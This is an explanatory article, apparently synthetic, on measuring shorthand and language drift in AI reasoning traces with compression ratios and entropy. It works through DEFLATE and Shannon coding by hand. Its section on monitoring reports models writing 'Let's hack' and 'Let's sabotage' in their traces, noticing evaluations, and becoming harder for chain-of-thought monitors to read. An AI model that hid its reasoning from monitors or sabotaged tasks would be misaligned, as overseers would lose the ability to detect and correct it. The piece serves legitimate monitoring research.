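# Compression ratios and entropy as measures of shorthand in AI reasoning traces

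## What does it mean for a reasoning trace to turn into shorthand?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its final answer. Developers read traces to check what their models are doing, which depends on the text staying readable. Some traces have become clipped, heavily abbreviated or odd. Two measures from information theory might detect this change with little computation. A compression ratio records how far a file-compression program can shrink a text. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode a symbol from a source whose probabilities are known.

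Shorthand here means text that expresses a reasoning step in fewer words or symbols than ordinary prose, whether or not anyone but the writer can read it. A chemist's formulas and a diarist's private cipher are both examples.

### Where traces come from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. It can compute only so much in a single step, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), Hashim compares this to jotting down your working on a hard math problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that nearly all frontier systems use the transformer architecture, in which information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens already written. A long enough chain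 of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the trace, which acts as the model's working memory.

People used to get traces by prompting a chatbot to "think step by step". Developers now train models to produce them, mainly through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final result regardless of how the reasoning reads. Many papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known early case. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), its developers used no supervised examples. They rewarded correct answers and a correct format, with the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. As training went on, the responses got longer and the answers got better.

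Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the reward down exactly. Call the problem *x*, the trace *z* and the correct answer *y*. The model earns 1 if its final answer equals *y* and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward on a problem is the probability that it ends up at *y*:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

The sum runs over every trace the model might write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. The trace appears nowhere else, so two traces that make the right answer equally likely are worth the same, even if one is clear English and only the model can understand the other. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training puts no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language, while supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts) does. Researchers disagree about how far real models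 move and why.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning drifted somewhat from ordinary prose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it was hard to read and often mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. To train its successor, DeepSeek's researchers first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, then added a reward for sticking to one language.

The other ingredient is the length penalty, a deduction from the training reward that grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers want them shorter. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) notes that most methods subtract the penalty from a constant such as 1. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer earns 0.9 after 1,000 tokens, 0.8 after 2,000, and nothing after 10,000, so too steep a penalty can hurt performance on hard problems.

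There are many ways to train a model to reason more briefly. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that ranks a model's attempts at the same problem and always places shorter correct answers above longer ones. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists another that gradually tightens a token limit during training. The simplest is truncation, where the trainer cuts the model off at a limit. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports that truncation, combined with some fixes to the rest of the training recipe, cut output length by over 70% and still beat the accuracy of all earlier baselines.

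A model can meet the same token target by dropping a pointless double-check, skipping a step that a reader needs, or abbreviating.

### Why anyone reads them

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, argue for using monitors, which are automated systems that read traces and flag anything suspicious so that someone can block the response or look more closely. They give two reasons to expect this to work. A model cannot finish hard tasks without writing its reasoning down, and it often writes its reasoning down on easier tasks too, though nothing guarantees that it will. Researchers have already found explicit statements such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the traces of misbehaving models. Traces have also exposed faulty tests, for instance by showing that a model had memorized the answer or had noticed that it was in an evaluation.

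The best quantitative support comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. This is a reason for some caution about length penalties, although the comparison varied how much a model reasoned rather than how tersely it wrote.

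More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Part of their evidence is that stronger base models can do more without writing anything down. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) names commercial pressure as another threat. But unwritten reasoning is a different problem from shorthand, and measuring the text can at best detect shorthand.

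Shorthand matters because the argument for monitoring assumes that people can decode the trace. If a model uses the trace as working memory, the information is somewhere in it, but a person may not be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use tokens to mean something completely different from what they usually mean. They think current models mostly don't, because training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words the way people do.

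### One step of algebra, written three ways

Here is the same step as a full sentence, in standard notation, and in a private abbreviation:

- Subtract 5 from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20, which leaves 3x = 15.
- 3x + 5 = 20 ⇒ 3x = 15
- E1 s5 T15

Anyone who remembers school algebra can read the notation, probably faster than the sentence. The abbreviation can't be understood without a key, but it contains the same information as the sentence for a reader who knows that E1 is the equation we started from, s5 means "subtract 5 from both sides", and T15 means "three x is 15".

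Whether a particular reader can follow shorthand depends on whether they share its code, the conventions that link its words and symbols to their meanings. The LessWrong essay *The unintelligibility is ours: notes on chain of thought* documents that DeepSeek's V3.2 model sometimes uses the Chinese for "at least" in an English trace, which would hardly slow down a bilingual reader. Understanding can also depend on where the reader starts. The same model, working on puzzles about events named after animals, wrote out a list of shortened names before using them, so someone who sees only a late excerpt may have to guess what the names mean.

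### Five ways a trace gets harder to read

Complaints about strange traces tend to run several things together. The algebra step helps to pull them apart.

| Pattern | The algebra step | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out predictable words | Subtract 5 both sides, 3x = 15 | Ordinary grammar |
| Leaving out whole steps | 3x + 5 = 20, so x = 5 | The skill to redo the missing step |
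| Inventing abbreviations | E1 s5 T15 | The key |
| Semantic drift | Divide 5 from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20, which leaves 3x = 15 | The knowledge that "divide" now means "subtract" |
| Needless repetition | 3x = 15. So 3x = 15. Yes, 3x = 15 | Patience |

Dropping predictable words is the mildest of these. On the animal puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 begins in more or less complete sentences and becomes terser as the trace goes on. Forms of "to be" get rarer, and the spaces after commas start to disappear, so a list reads 1,2,3,4. The result looks like rough notes, which most people can follow if they understand the problem.

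Missing steps are harder to spot, because every remaining sentence may be good English. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip critical reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives separate scores for legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needed. The line "3x + 5 = 20, so x = 5" is legible but falls slightly short on coverage because it omits the step 3x = 15.

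Abbreviations attract a lot of attention, perhaps because they look the most like a new language. But they don't reliably save tokens. According to the LessWrong essay, "Dog" takes one token, while DeepSeek's shortened form, "Dg", takes two.

Semantic drift is a change in what a word is used to mean, and it can happen without changing the word's spelling or frequency. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, the trace of a small model that they trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. One commenter on the LessWrong essay considers drift a worse problem for legibility than terseness, which seems right, since readers who see "E1 s5 T15" at least know that they don't understand it, but they have no such warning with "divide". Odd usage isn't always short. Sullivan and Koller quote a line in the style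 of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", next to its plain English equivalent, "Only owners can merge."

Repetition makes a trace longer, so it is the opposite of shorthand, but it belongs on the list because it also makes traces harder to read and appears alongside the other patterns. OpenAI's o3 model produced the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Another commenter on the essay describes a trace that went through the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in a further comment, foreign words were more frequent when that model's reasoning had degraded into loops. A monitor reading such a passage has to work out whether the model is using an unfamiliar code or is stuck.

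### Three things people mean by "compression"

The word "compression" causes much confusion in this literature. It can mean shortening an existing trace by cutting whatever contributes little to the answer, or training a model to write less in the first place. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes methods that combine the two, in which researchers build "compressed" traces and then train a model to imitate them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list "CoT compression" among the ways their test models had become harder to monitor, also referring to how the model writes.

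To compute a trace's compression ratio, you run the unedited text through a file-compression program, such as one that makes zip archives, and divide the compressed size by the original size. If 1,000 bytes shrink to 400, the ratio is 0.4. A lower ratio means the text is more repetitive. Only the compressed file's size is used, and compressing the trace doesn't change the model.

These meanings can conflict. Removing predictable words from a trace makes it more compressed in the everyday sense, but it also leaves less of the repetition and predictability that file-compression programs exploit. The compression ratio therefore tends to go up, and the tersest traces may compress worst.

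### Why a cheap number is tempting

A developer may have millions of traces, too many for people to realistically read. Past studies have asked human annotators or strong language models to judge whether a trace makes sense. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* argues that these studies define legibility inconsistently, and that such judges are poorly suited to settings where money is tight or the model under study is more capable than its overseers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lowers the cost with a prompt that any generally capable language model can run, but the judge is still a model, and it may follow parts of a trace that a person would not.

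Sullivan and Koller take a more principled approach and define language drift as a distance between a model's output and the distribution of human language, but they acknowledge that this distribution is intractable to compute in practice. The LessWrong essay instead counts forms of "to be" and missing spaces, which can be computed, though its author called these measures crude.

A compression ratio avoids all of this. An ordinary computer can calculate it in a fraction of a second, and the result is the same every time if the program and settings are the same. It requires no annotator and no theory of what good reasoning looks like. But it is still unclear whether it can substitute for a reader. "3x + 5 = 20 ⇒ 3x = 15" and "E1 s5 T15" are both short and contain little waste, but a schoolchild can read only the first. A useful substitute for a reader would have to distinguish between them.

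## How does a compression program turn a trace into a number?

A file-compression program rewrites a text in fewer bytes, from which a matching program can restore the original exactly. This only works if parts of the text are predictable from other parts, so the size of the compressed file reflects how predictable the text was to that program. Entropy makes the idea of predictability precise and sets a limit on compression that no program can beat on average.

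### Entropy and the limit on compression

Both the definition and the limit come from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). One of its examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D at random, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Rare letters are more informative than common ones. A letter with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for an A, 2 for a B, and 3 for a C or a D. Entropy, written H, is the average over all the letters, weighted by how often each one occurs:

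H = −Σ p log₂ p = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits per letter

If the four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four symbols. If the source produced only A, the entropy would be zero.

The obvious way to store these letters uses two binary digits for each (00, 01, 10, 11). Shannon's code instead uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. This shortens the string ABACABAD from 16 digits to 14 (01001100100111), or 1.75 per letter. The code needs no separators because no letter's code is the beginning of another's.

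Nobody can improve on 1.75 for this source. According to Shannon's source coding theorem, a lossless code must use at least H bits per symbol on average, and it can get as close to H as you like by handling the symbols in large enough blocks. If L is the average number of bits per symbol, then every lossless code satisfies

L ≥ H

and if the symbols are independent of each other, there is a code that handles N of them at a time and achieves

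L < H + 1/N

Coding 100 symbols at a time therefore wastes less than a hundredth of a bit per symbol.

Shannon called the share of a text that is determined by the structure of the language, rather than chosen freely by the writer, its redundancy. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. One way to check this was to delete letters from a passage and see whether someone could restore them. A passage gets longer when translated into Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words, so the same content can be written with more or less redundancy.

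This is harder to apply to a reasoning trace, because the theorem assumes known probabilities and nobody has a table of probabilities for what a reasoning model will write next. A compression program has to work from the text it is given, and it can exploit only certain kinds of pattern. Shannon's example is the digits of π. A calculation determines every digit, so their entropy is zero, but a coder that doesn't use the calculation has to treat them as random.

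An ordinary compression program can miss patterns that would let it shrink a text much further. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) cut a billion bytes of Wikipedia into short chunks, which gzip reduced to 48.1% of their original size. Using the language model Llama 2 as a compressor reduced the same chunks to 8.9%, not counting the size of the model itself. Llama 2 had already learned many patterns of English in training, whereas gzip starts with none.

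### Working through DEFLATE by hand

The zlib library and the gzip program both compress data with a method called DEFLATE, which combines two older techniques (Deutsch, 1996, *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*). LZ77, which Lempel and Ziv published in 1977, replaces repeated strings with pointers to an earlier copy. Huffman coding then gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes.

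In the LZ77 stage, the program moves through the text from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest string starting there that has already occurred within the previous 32,768 bytes. If it finds a match of at least three bytes, it can write a back-reference, which consists of a length and a distance. Otherwise it writes the next character unchanged, as a "literal". Some versions check whether a longer match starts one character later before using the first one.

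Take a fragment of a trace in which a model tries out values of x:

check x=3; check x=4; check x=5;

The fragment has 32 characters, and LZ77 handles them as follows:

1. There is nothing to copy at the start, so the program writes "check x=3;" and the space after it as 11 literals.
2. The next eight characters, "check x=", also occurred 11 characters earlier. The program writes "copy 8 from 11 back".
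3. The "4" is new, so it becomes a literal.
4. The next ten characters, "; check x=", also occurred 11 characters earlier. The program writes "copy 10 from 11 back".
5. The "5" is new, and the final semicolon is too short to match by itself, so both become literals.

That makes 14 literals and two back-references, which cover 14 + 8 + 10 = 32 characters. The second back-reference starts with the semicolon that ends one check and runs into the next. The program matches strings of bytes regardless of the boundaries between words or reasoning steps.

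The program then applies Huffman coding. It joins the two rarest symbols, treats the pair as a single symbol with their combined frequency, and repeats this until all the symbols are in one tree. For Shannon's four letters, C and D join first, then B joins them, then A, so C and D get three-digit codes, B gets a two-digit code and A gets a one-digit code. DEFLATE uses one Huffman code for literals and lengths together, and another for distances. For a long text, the program usually builds codes to suit that text and has to store a description of them in the compressed file.

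Deutsch also provides a ready-made code that needs no description, and this makes it possible to work out the cost of a short text by hand. With this code, each ordinary keyboard character costs 8 bits, the same as in the original, so any savings have to come from the back-references. Each of the two back-references above costs 14 bits: 7 for the length, 5 for a range of distances (9 to 12) and 2 to pick out the distance 11 within that range. The first one replaces 64 bits of text and the second replaces 80. The program also needs 3 bits to open the block and 7 to mark its end. The total is

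3 + (14 × 8) + (2 × 14) + 7 = 150 bits

which takes up 19 bytes. Dividing by the 32 bytes of the original gives the compression ratio:

ratio = 19 / 32 ≈ 0.59

The same arithmetic works for variations on the fragment. The table leaves out the extra bytes that zlib or gzip would add before and after the compressed data.

| Text | Original bytes | Compressed bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| check x=3; | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
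| The same, continued to x=5 | 32 | 19 | 0.59 |
| The same, continued to x=9 | 76 | 30 | 0.39 |
| x=3; x=4; x=5; | 14 | 13 | 0.93 |
| The same, continued to x=9 | 34 | 24 | 0.71 |

A single check gets bigger when compressed, because it contains no repeats to copy and the program still adds opening and closing bits. Dropping the word "check" raises the ratio from 0.59 to 0.93 for three values of x, even though anyone who could follow the first version could follow the second. Adding more checks in the same style also changes the ratio, from 0.59 for three checks to 0.39 for seven.

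### Reading the scale

Some definitions of the ratio make higher values mean more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares ways of measuring repetition in model outputs, describes the ratio in its introduction as compressed size over original size, but its formula divides the original size by the compressed size. A "high compression ratio" could therefore mean a lot of repetition or very little, so it helps to check the formula before comparing results from different papers.

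English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, according to Deutsch, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.33 to 0.40. Random bytes don't shrink at all, and Delétang and colleagues measured gzip's compression ratio on them as 100.0%. No lossless program can shrink every possible input, since there are fewer short files than long ones.

Gibberish made of letters falls in between, so a completely meaningless trace can still score well below 1. Shannon's sample of text in which the 26 letters and the space are equally likely begins XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ. Each symbol in such a text carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits but takes up 8 bits in an ordinary text file, so a long stretch of it would have a ratio of about 0.6.

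### Shorter traces get higher ratios

At the start of a text, a program like gzip has no earlier text to refer back to. As the text goes on, more of what comes next has already appeared, and the space needed to describe the Huffman codes is spread over more bytes. The ratio therefore tends to fall with length, whatever the style.

Delétang and colleagues compressed the same text in two ways and got very different ratios. When they ran gzip on the whole billion bytes of Wikipedia at once, the ratio was 0.323. When they cut the text into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately, it was 0.481. They counted the file header only once for all the chunks, so repeated headers don't explain the gap. For LZMA2, the method used in the program 7-Zip, the ratio rose from 0.230 for the whole text to 0.500 for the chunks.

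The same thing happens with texts of different lengths. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* used gzip to compress 500 news articles joined together, then only the first three sentences of each, which were about a sixth as long. Converted to compressed size over original size, the ratio was 0.38 for the full articles and 0.42 for the openings, although journalists wrote both. The paper concludes that scores aren't meaningfully comparable when lengths differ.

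This is a serious problem for anyone looking for shorthand, because the most interesting traces come from models under pressure to write less. A length penalty could teach a model to stop after three checks instead of seven, and the ratio would rise even if the model worded its checks the same way. In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report higher ratios after training that also shortened the traces, and they interpret the increase as reduced redundancy. Some of the increase over the starting model is what you would expect from shorter traces alone.

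Length isn't the only thing that affects the ratio in real traces, since long traces are often long because the model got stuck and repeated itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) calculated average ratios for 12 models in two ways, once weighting every trace equally and once giving longer traces more weight. The second average was lower for all 12. The difference is probably partly the mechanical effect of length and partly real repetition, but the two averages can't separate them.

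### Other things that distort the ratio

Compression formats add bytes of their own to the compressed data, which affects the ratio most when the trace is short. *ZLIB Compressed Data Format Specification version 3.3* (Deutsch and Gailly, 1996) puts 2 bytes before the data and a 4-byte checksum after it. *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) requires a 10-byte header and an 8-byte trailer. A gzip file can also store the original file's name, so a longer name can raise the ratio. The zlib wrapper would bring the three-check fragment from the 19 bytes worked out above to 25 bytes, a ratio of 0.78. The gzip wrapper would bring it to at least 37 bytes, more than the original. For a trace of 10,000 bytes, the two formats' ratios differ by only about 0.001.

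Kaiser and colleagues cap their ratio at 1, so a very short text that grows under compression scores 1. The cap is sensible for flagging redundancy, but it hides differences among the shortest texts.

**The search window.** DEFLATE looks for repeated text only in the previous 32,768 bytes, which is very roughly 8,000 tokens of English. One model tested by Kaiser and colleagues averaged about 15,000 tokens per problem. If such a model restates the problem near the end of its trace, DEFLATE may treat the restatement as new text. When researchers join many traces into one file before compressing it, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does with news summaries, DEFLATE can also match phrases across neighboring outputs. The ratio then depends partly on how similar those outputs are, which helps researchers find boilerplate but means the ratio doesn't measure a property of any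 single trace.

**Scripts and encodings.** Compression programs work on bytes, and the number of bytes per character depends on how the computer stores the text. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek letter takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. The arrow in "3x + 5 = 20 ⇒ 3x = 15" also takes three, so the line has 21 characters but 23 bytes. When a model switches from English to Chinese, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero often did, both the original and the compressed size change for reasons that have little to do with how tersely it reasons. The encoding can distort the ratio even within one language. Saving an English trace in UTF-16, which adds a zero byte to each letter, doubles its original size but adds almost no information, so its ratio drops.

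**Digits and formulas.** A random digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information but takes up 8 bits in the file, so a program can't compress a long string of unrelated digits below a ratio of about 0.42. That is a little above the usual range for English. A trace full of fresh arithmetic will therefore tend to have a higher ratio than one full of prose, even though the numbers aren't private shorthand. Algebra can lower the ratio, because when a model copies a long equation from line to line, the program can replace the repeated parts with references to earlier text. Which effect is larger depends on the problem.

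The ratio is calculated on bytes, but length penalties and bills are based on tokens. A text that is shorter in bytes can be longer in tokens. For example, DeepSeek's shortening of "Dog" to "Dg" removes a byte but adds a token. Kaiser and colleagues multiply the number of tokens in a trace by its ratio to estimate how many tokens would be left without the redundancy. This is a reasonable rough index, but it assumes that redundancy in bytes translates directly into redundancy in tokens. Delétang and colleagues point out that splitting text into tokens is already a kind of compression, since a common word may need only one token. A ratio calculated on token numbers would therefore not be comparable with one calculated on bytes.

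### A procedure for fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model writes more densely after training with a length penalty. If they compared its average compression ratio before and after training, the result would also reflect all the distortions described above. They can avoid most of these distortions, although the fixes have drawbacks.

Both versions of the model should work on the same problems, and the researchers should compare their traces problem by problem. This removes differences in subject matter, such as how many digits the problems involve or how often a long name comes up. The choice of problems matters a lot in practice. Kaiser and colleagues ranked ten models by their compression ratios on a logic benchmark called CogniLoad and on three other benchmarks. The rank correlations between CogniLoad and the other three were −0.15, 0.20 and 0.32, where 1 would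 mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relationship. With only ten models these figures are rough, but they give no reason to think that a ratio from one benchmark carries over to another.

Only the trace should go into the compressor, without the final answer or any formatting around it. Reporting correct and incorrect attempts separately also helps. Across the 25 models that Kaiser and colleagues tested on CogniLoad, wrong answers used 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones on average, so a model that simply became more accurate would also write shorter traces.

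To remove the length artefact, the researchers cut every trace into windows of a size chosen in advance, such as 2,048 bytes, compress each window separately and average the results. This also gives the fixed bytes the same weight in every window. In the example with x, dropping "check" raised the ratio by 0.34 for three values of x. Between texts of nearly equal length (32 and 34 bytes), the gap is only 0.12, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect came from the text being shorter. Comparing an equal number of steps wouldn't have fixed this, because the gap is still 0.32 with seven values of x in each version.

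*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* used a simpler version, cutting every summary to the length of the shortest. The compression ratios then showed model-written summaries to be more repetitive than human ones, and the two models that had looked most repetitive on one dataset were still among the most repetitive. The paper calls this method crude and impractical for leaderboards, because adding a new, shorter source means recalculating everything. Fixing the window size in advance avoids that recalculation.

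Windows do have drawbacks. A program that compresses 2,048 bytes at a time can't detect a paragraph that recurs every 5,000 bytes, so a trace that repeats itself in a long loop may look fine. Traces shorter than the window drop out of the comparison, and they are the most likely to contain shorthand. Researchers should pick a window that nearly all the traces can fill, and report how many were too short. They should also compare the same parts of the traces, because some models get terser as a trace goes on. If one version has only early windows and the other has many late ones, the comparison will partly measure position in the trace.

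Reporting the compression program, level, wrapper, text encoding and direction of the ratio helps rule out differences that come from software. These differences can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Delétang and colleagues found that LZMA2 clearly beat gzip on the full Wikipedia text but did slightly worse on 2,048-byte chunks. The compression level also affects the result, because faster settings search less thoroughly for matches. For short windows, it makes sense to subtract the wrapper's bytes or use DEFLATE without a wrapper.

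Deutsch and Gailly mention another option for short texts, a preset dictionary. This is sample text that the program processes beforehand, so that it has something to refer back to from the first byte. It would help with very short traces, but it would change what the ratio measures, because a trace that resembled the dictionary would score low even if it never repeated itself.

As a control, the researchers shuffle the words in each window and compress it again. The shuffled window has the same words, each appearing as often as before, but most of the repeated phrases are gone. It is much like the samples Shannon made by drawing words independently at their normal English frequencies, one of which begins "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD."

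The difference between the original and shuffled ratios shows how much of the compression depended on word order, because subtracting removes most of the effect of vocabulary, spelling and digits. If training raises the original ratio but doesn't change the shuffled one, the model is repeating fewer phrases. If both rise by the same amount, the words have changed, perhaps because the model dropped "the" and "is" or started using more symbols. A single shuffle may compress unusually well or badly, so it is better to average several. Splitting the text into words also takes some care, since formulas may contain no spaces and ordinary Chinese doesn't use them.

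Comparing a trace's compression ratio with the ratio for human solutions to the same problems accounts for the part that comes from the subject, because people also have to write the equations and numbers that the problems call for. Without this baseline, the only reference point is the range for general English text, and mathematical writing is different. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* similarly uses human-written articles and summaries as reference points, though it warns that web text can contain repetitive material left over from page layouts.

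Choosing human text to compare with the trace is probably the hardest step. Published solutions are usually polished and short, while a trace includes false starts and double-checks, so people's rough working would be a fairer match. Many solutions to school math problems are too short to fill a 2,048-byte window. Joining several would fill it, but the program could then compress phrases that recur across solutions, so it may be better to use smaller windows for both the human and the model text.

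In a hypothetical example, a length penalty cuts a model's average trace from 8,000 bytes to 3,000, and the ratio for whole traces rises from 0.34 to 0.40. If the ratio for 2,048-byte windows stays at 0.47, length can account for the entire rise, and there is no sign of a denser style. If the window ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.52 while the ratio for shuffled windows doesn't change, the model is repeating phrases less. If human solutions to the same problems also have a ratio of 0.52 in windows of that size, the model is now about as repetitive as a person writing out the mathematics.

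## Which entropy is being measured, and whose uncertainty is it?

Many studies measure reasoning traces with a language model instead of a file-compression program, because a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. They tend to call the result "entropy", but papers use that name for several quantities. Some describe the text itself, and others describe how uncertain the model was when generating it. A related quantity, surprisal, measures how unexpected the text is to a particular reader.

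### Counting the words on the page

The simplest version needs only the text. You count how often each token appears, treat the shares as probabilities, and apply Shannon's formula. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses this "token entropy" to measure how varied the wording is in sets of training examples:

H₁ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of token i. Take the trace "so 3x = 15 so x = 5", counting each item between spaces as a token. "So" and "=" appear twice and the other four tokens appear once, so with logarithms to base 2

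H₁ = 2 × (1/4 × 2) + 4 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.5 bits per token

Shuffling the tokens doesn't change this entropy. Counting pairs or longer runs of tokens (n-grams) makes the measure sensitive to order but not to meaning, so it still can't detect a private code that replaces words one for one. If the model always wrote "blick" for "so" and "Q7" for "3x", every count would stay the same and the entropy would still be exactly 2.5 bits.

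### How sure was the writer?

Most papers on reasoning traces mean something else by token entropy. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, calculate the entropy of those probabilities:

H(t | c) = −Σ p(w | c) log₂ p(w | c)

Here c is the context (the problem plus everything written so far), and the sum runs over every token w that could come next. Nobody can compute the sum from the finished text alone, because it also depends on tokens the model might have written but didn't.

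Low next-token entropy means that the writer was sure what came next. That is different from a reader finding it obvious. Consider the abbreviated algebra step "E1 s5 T15", treating each item as one token. Suppose a model that has used this code for pages gives T15 a probability of 0.99 and one other label the remaining 0.01. Its entropy at that point is

−(0.99 × log₂ 0.99) − (0.01 × log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

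A newcomer might have worked out only that the last item is one of 64 labels, which seem equally likely to them, so their entropy at the same point is 6 bits. Conversely, a model that assigns equal probability to "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 1 bit, even though the choice doesn't matter to the reader.

To score a whole reasoning step, Li and colleagues add up the entropies of its tokens and call the total step entropy:

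H(S) = Σ H(tⱼ | cⱼ)

Long steps get high total entropy simply because they contain more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average, which is how *InfoDensity* (2026) defines per-step entropy. Using the mean instead of the sum can reverse how two steps rank. A step of 4 tokens with entropies of 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits has a sum of 1.6 and a mean of 0.4, while a step of 20 tokens with 0.1 bits each has a sum of 2.0 and a mean of 0.1. Li and colleagues recommend the mean, although their description of the pruning procedure refers to the sum.

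### How surprised is the reader?

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a given reader assigned to the token that actually came next:

s(t) = −log₂ q(t | c)

where q stands for the reader's probabilities. For T15, the surprisal is 6 bits to the newcomer and about 0.01 bits to the writer. The reader can also be a second model. In *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-Max writes the traces and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, supplies the probabilities.

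A reader's entropy is the average surprisal they would get if their predicted probabilities were right. A reader who confidently expects the wrong token has low entropy but high surprisal when the actual token appears. To account for this difference, the paper subtracts the smaller model's entropy from its surprisal and divides by the standard deviation implied by the model's predicted probabilities, so a token stands out only if it is more surprising than those probabilities would lead one to expect.

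Averaging the reader's surprisal over everything the writer might write gives the cross-entropy, and subtracting the writer's own entropy gives the KL divergence:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p)

The KL divergence is the number of extra bits a reader needs when their expectations are wrong. For the newcomer reading the last item of the abbreviation, it is 6 − 0.08 = 5.92 bits.

Changing the model that supplies the probabilities can change the numbers a lot. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to make predictions at every position in 2,000 traces written by QwQ-32B. Outside common phrases, QwQ-32B's average entropy was 1.27 bits and Qwen3-30B-A3B's was 1.98. The two models should be unusually well matched, because they come from the same family and use closely related vocabularies. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Qwen3-8B assigned the solution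 steps of real students an average likelihood of 0.11, against 0.33 for the solutions in the comparison group. By this measure, ordinary human working can look less predictable than machine text.

Low surprisal doesn't make a trace useful to its reader. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that training smaller models on the traces they predicted best often failed to improve their reasoning. Traces with very high surprisal also did poorly, and some with moderate surprisal worked better.

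### What is the writer unsure about?

Next-token entropy is very uneven within a trace. In the data from *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because the reasoning could go in different directions at those tokens.

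Many high-entropy tokens are words like "wait" and "thus". *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that the top 5% of tokens in each trace were mostly transition markers rather than technical terms. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan the solution, and many reflect only a choice of phrasing.

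Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the choices that a single entropy figure mixes together. Let s be the probability that the next token is a connective or a piece of formatting. Then

H = H(s) + s × H(connective) + (1 − s) × H(content)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next. The other two are the uncertainty about which connective and which piece of content it would be. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or continue with the math, has four equally likely connectives to choose from, and has only one possible continuation of the math. The entropy is 1 + (½ × 2) + (½ × 0) = 2 bits. If the model is certain to write a number but two numbers are equally likely, the entropy is only 1 bit, even though the calculation is in doubt here and wasn't in the first case.

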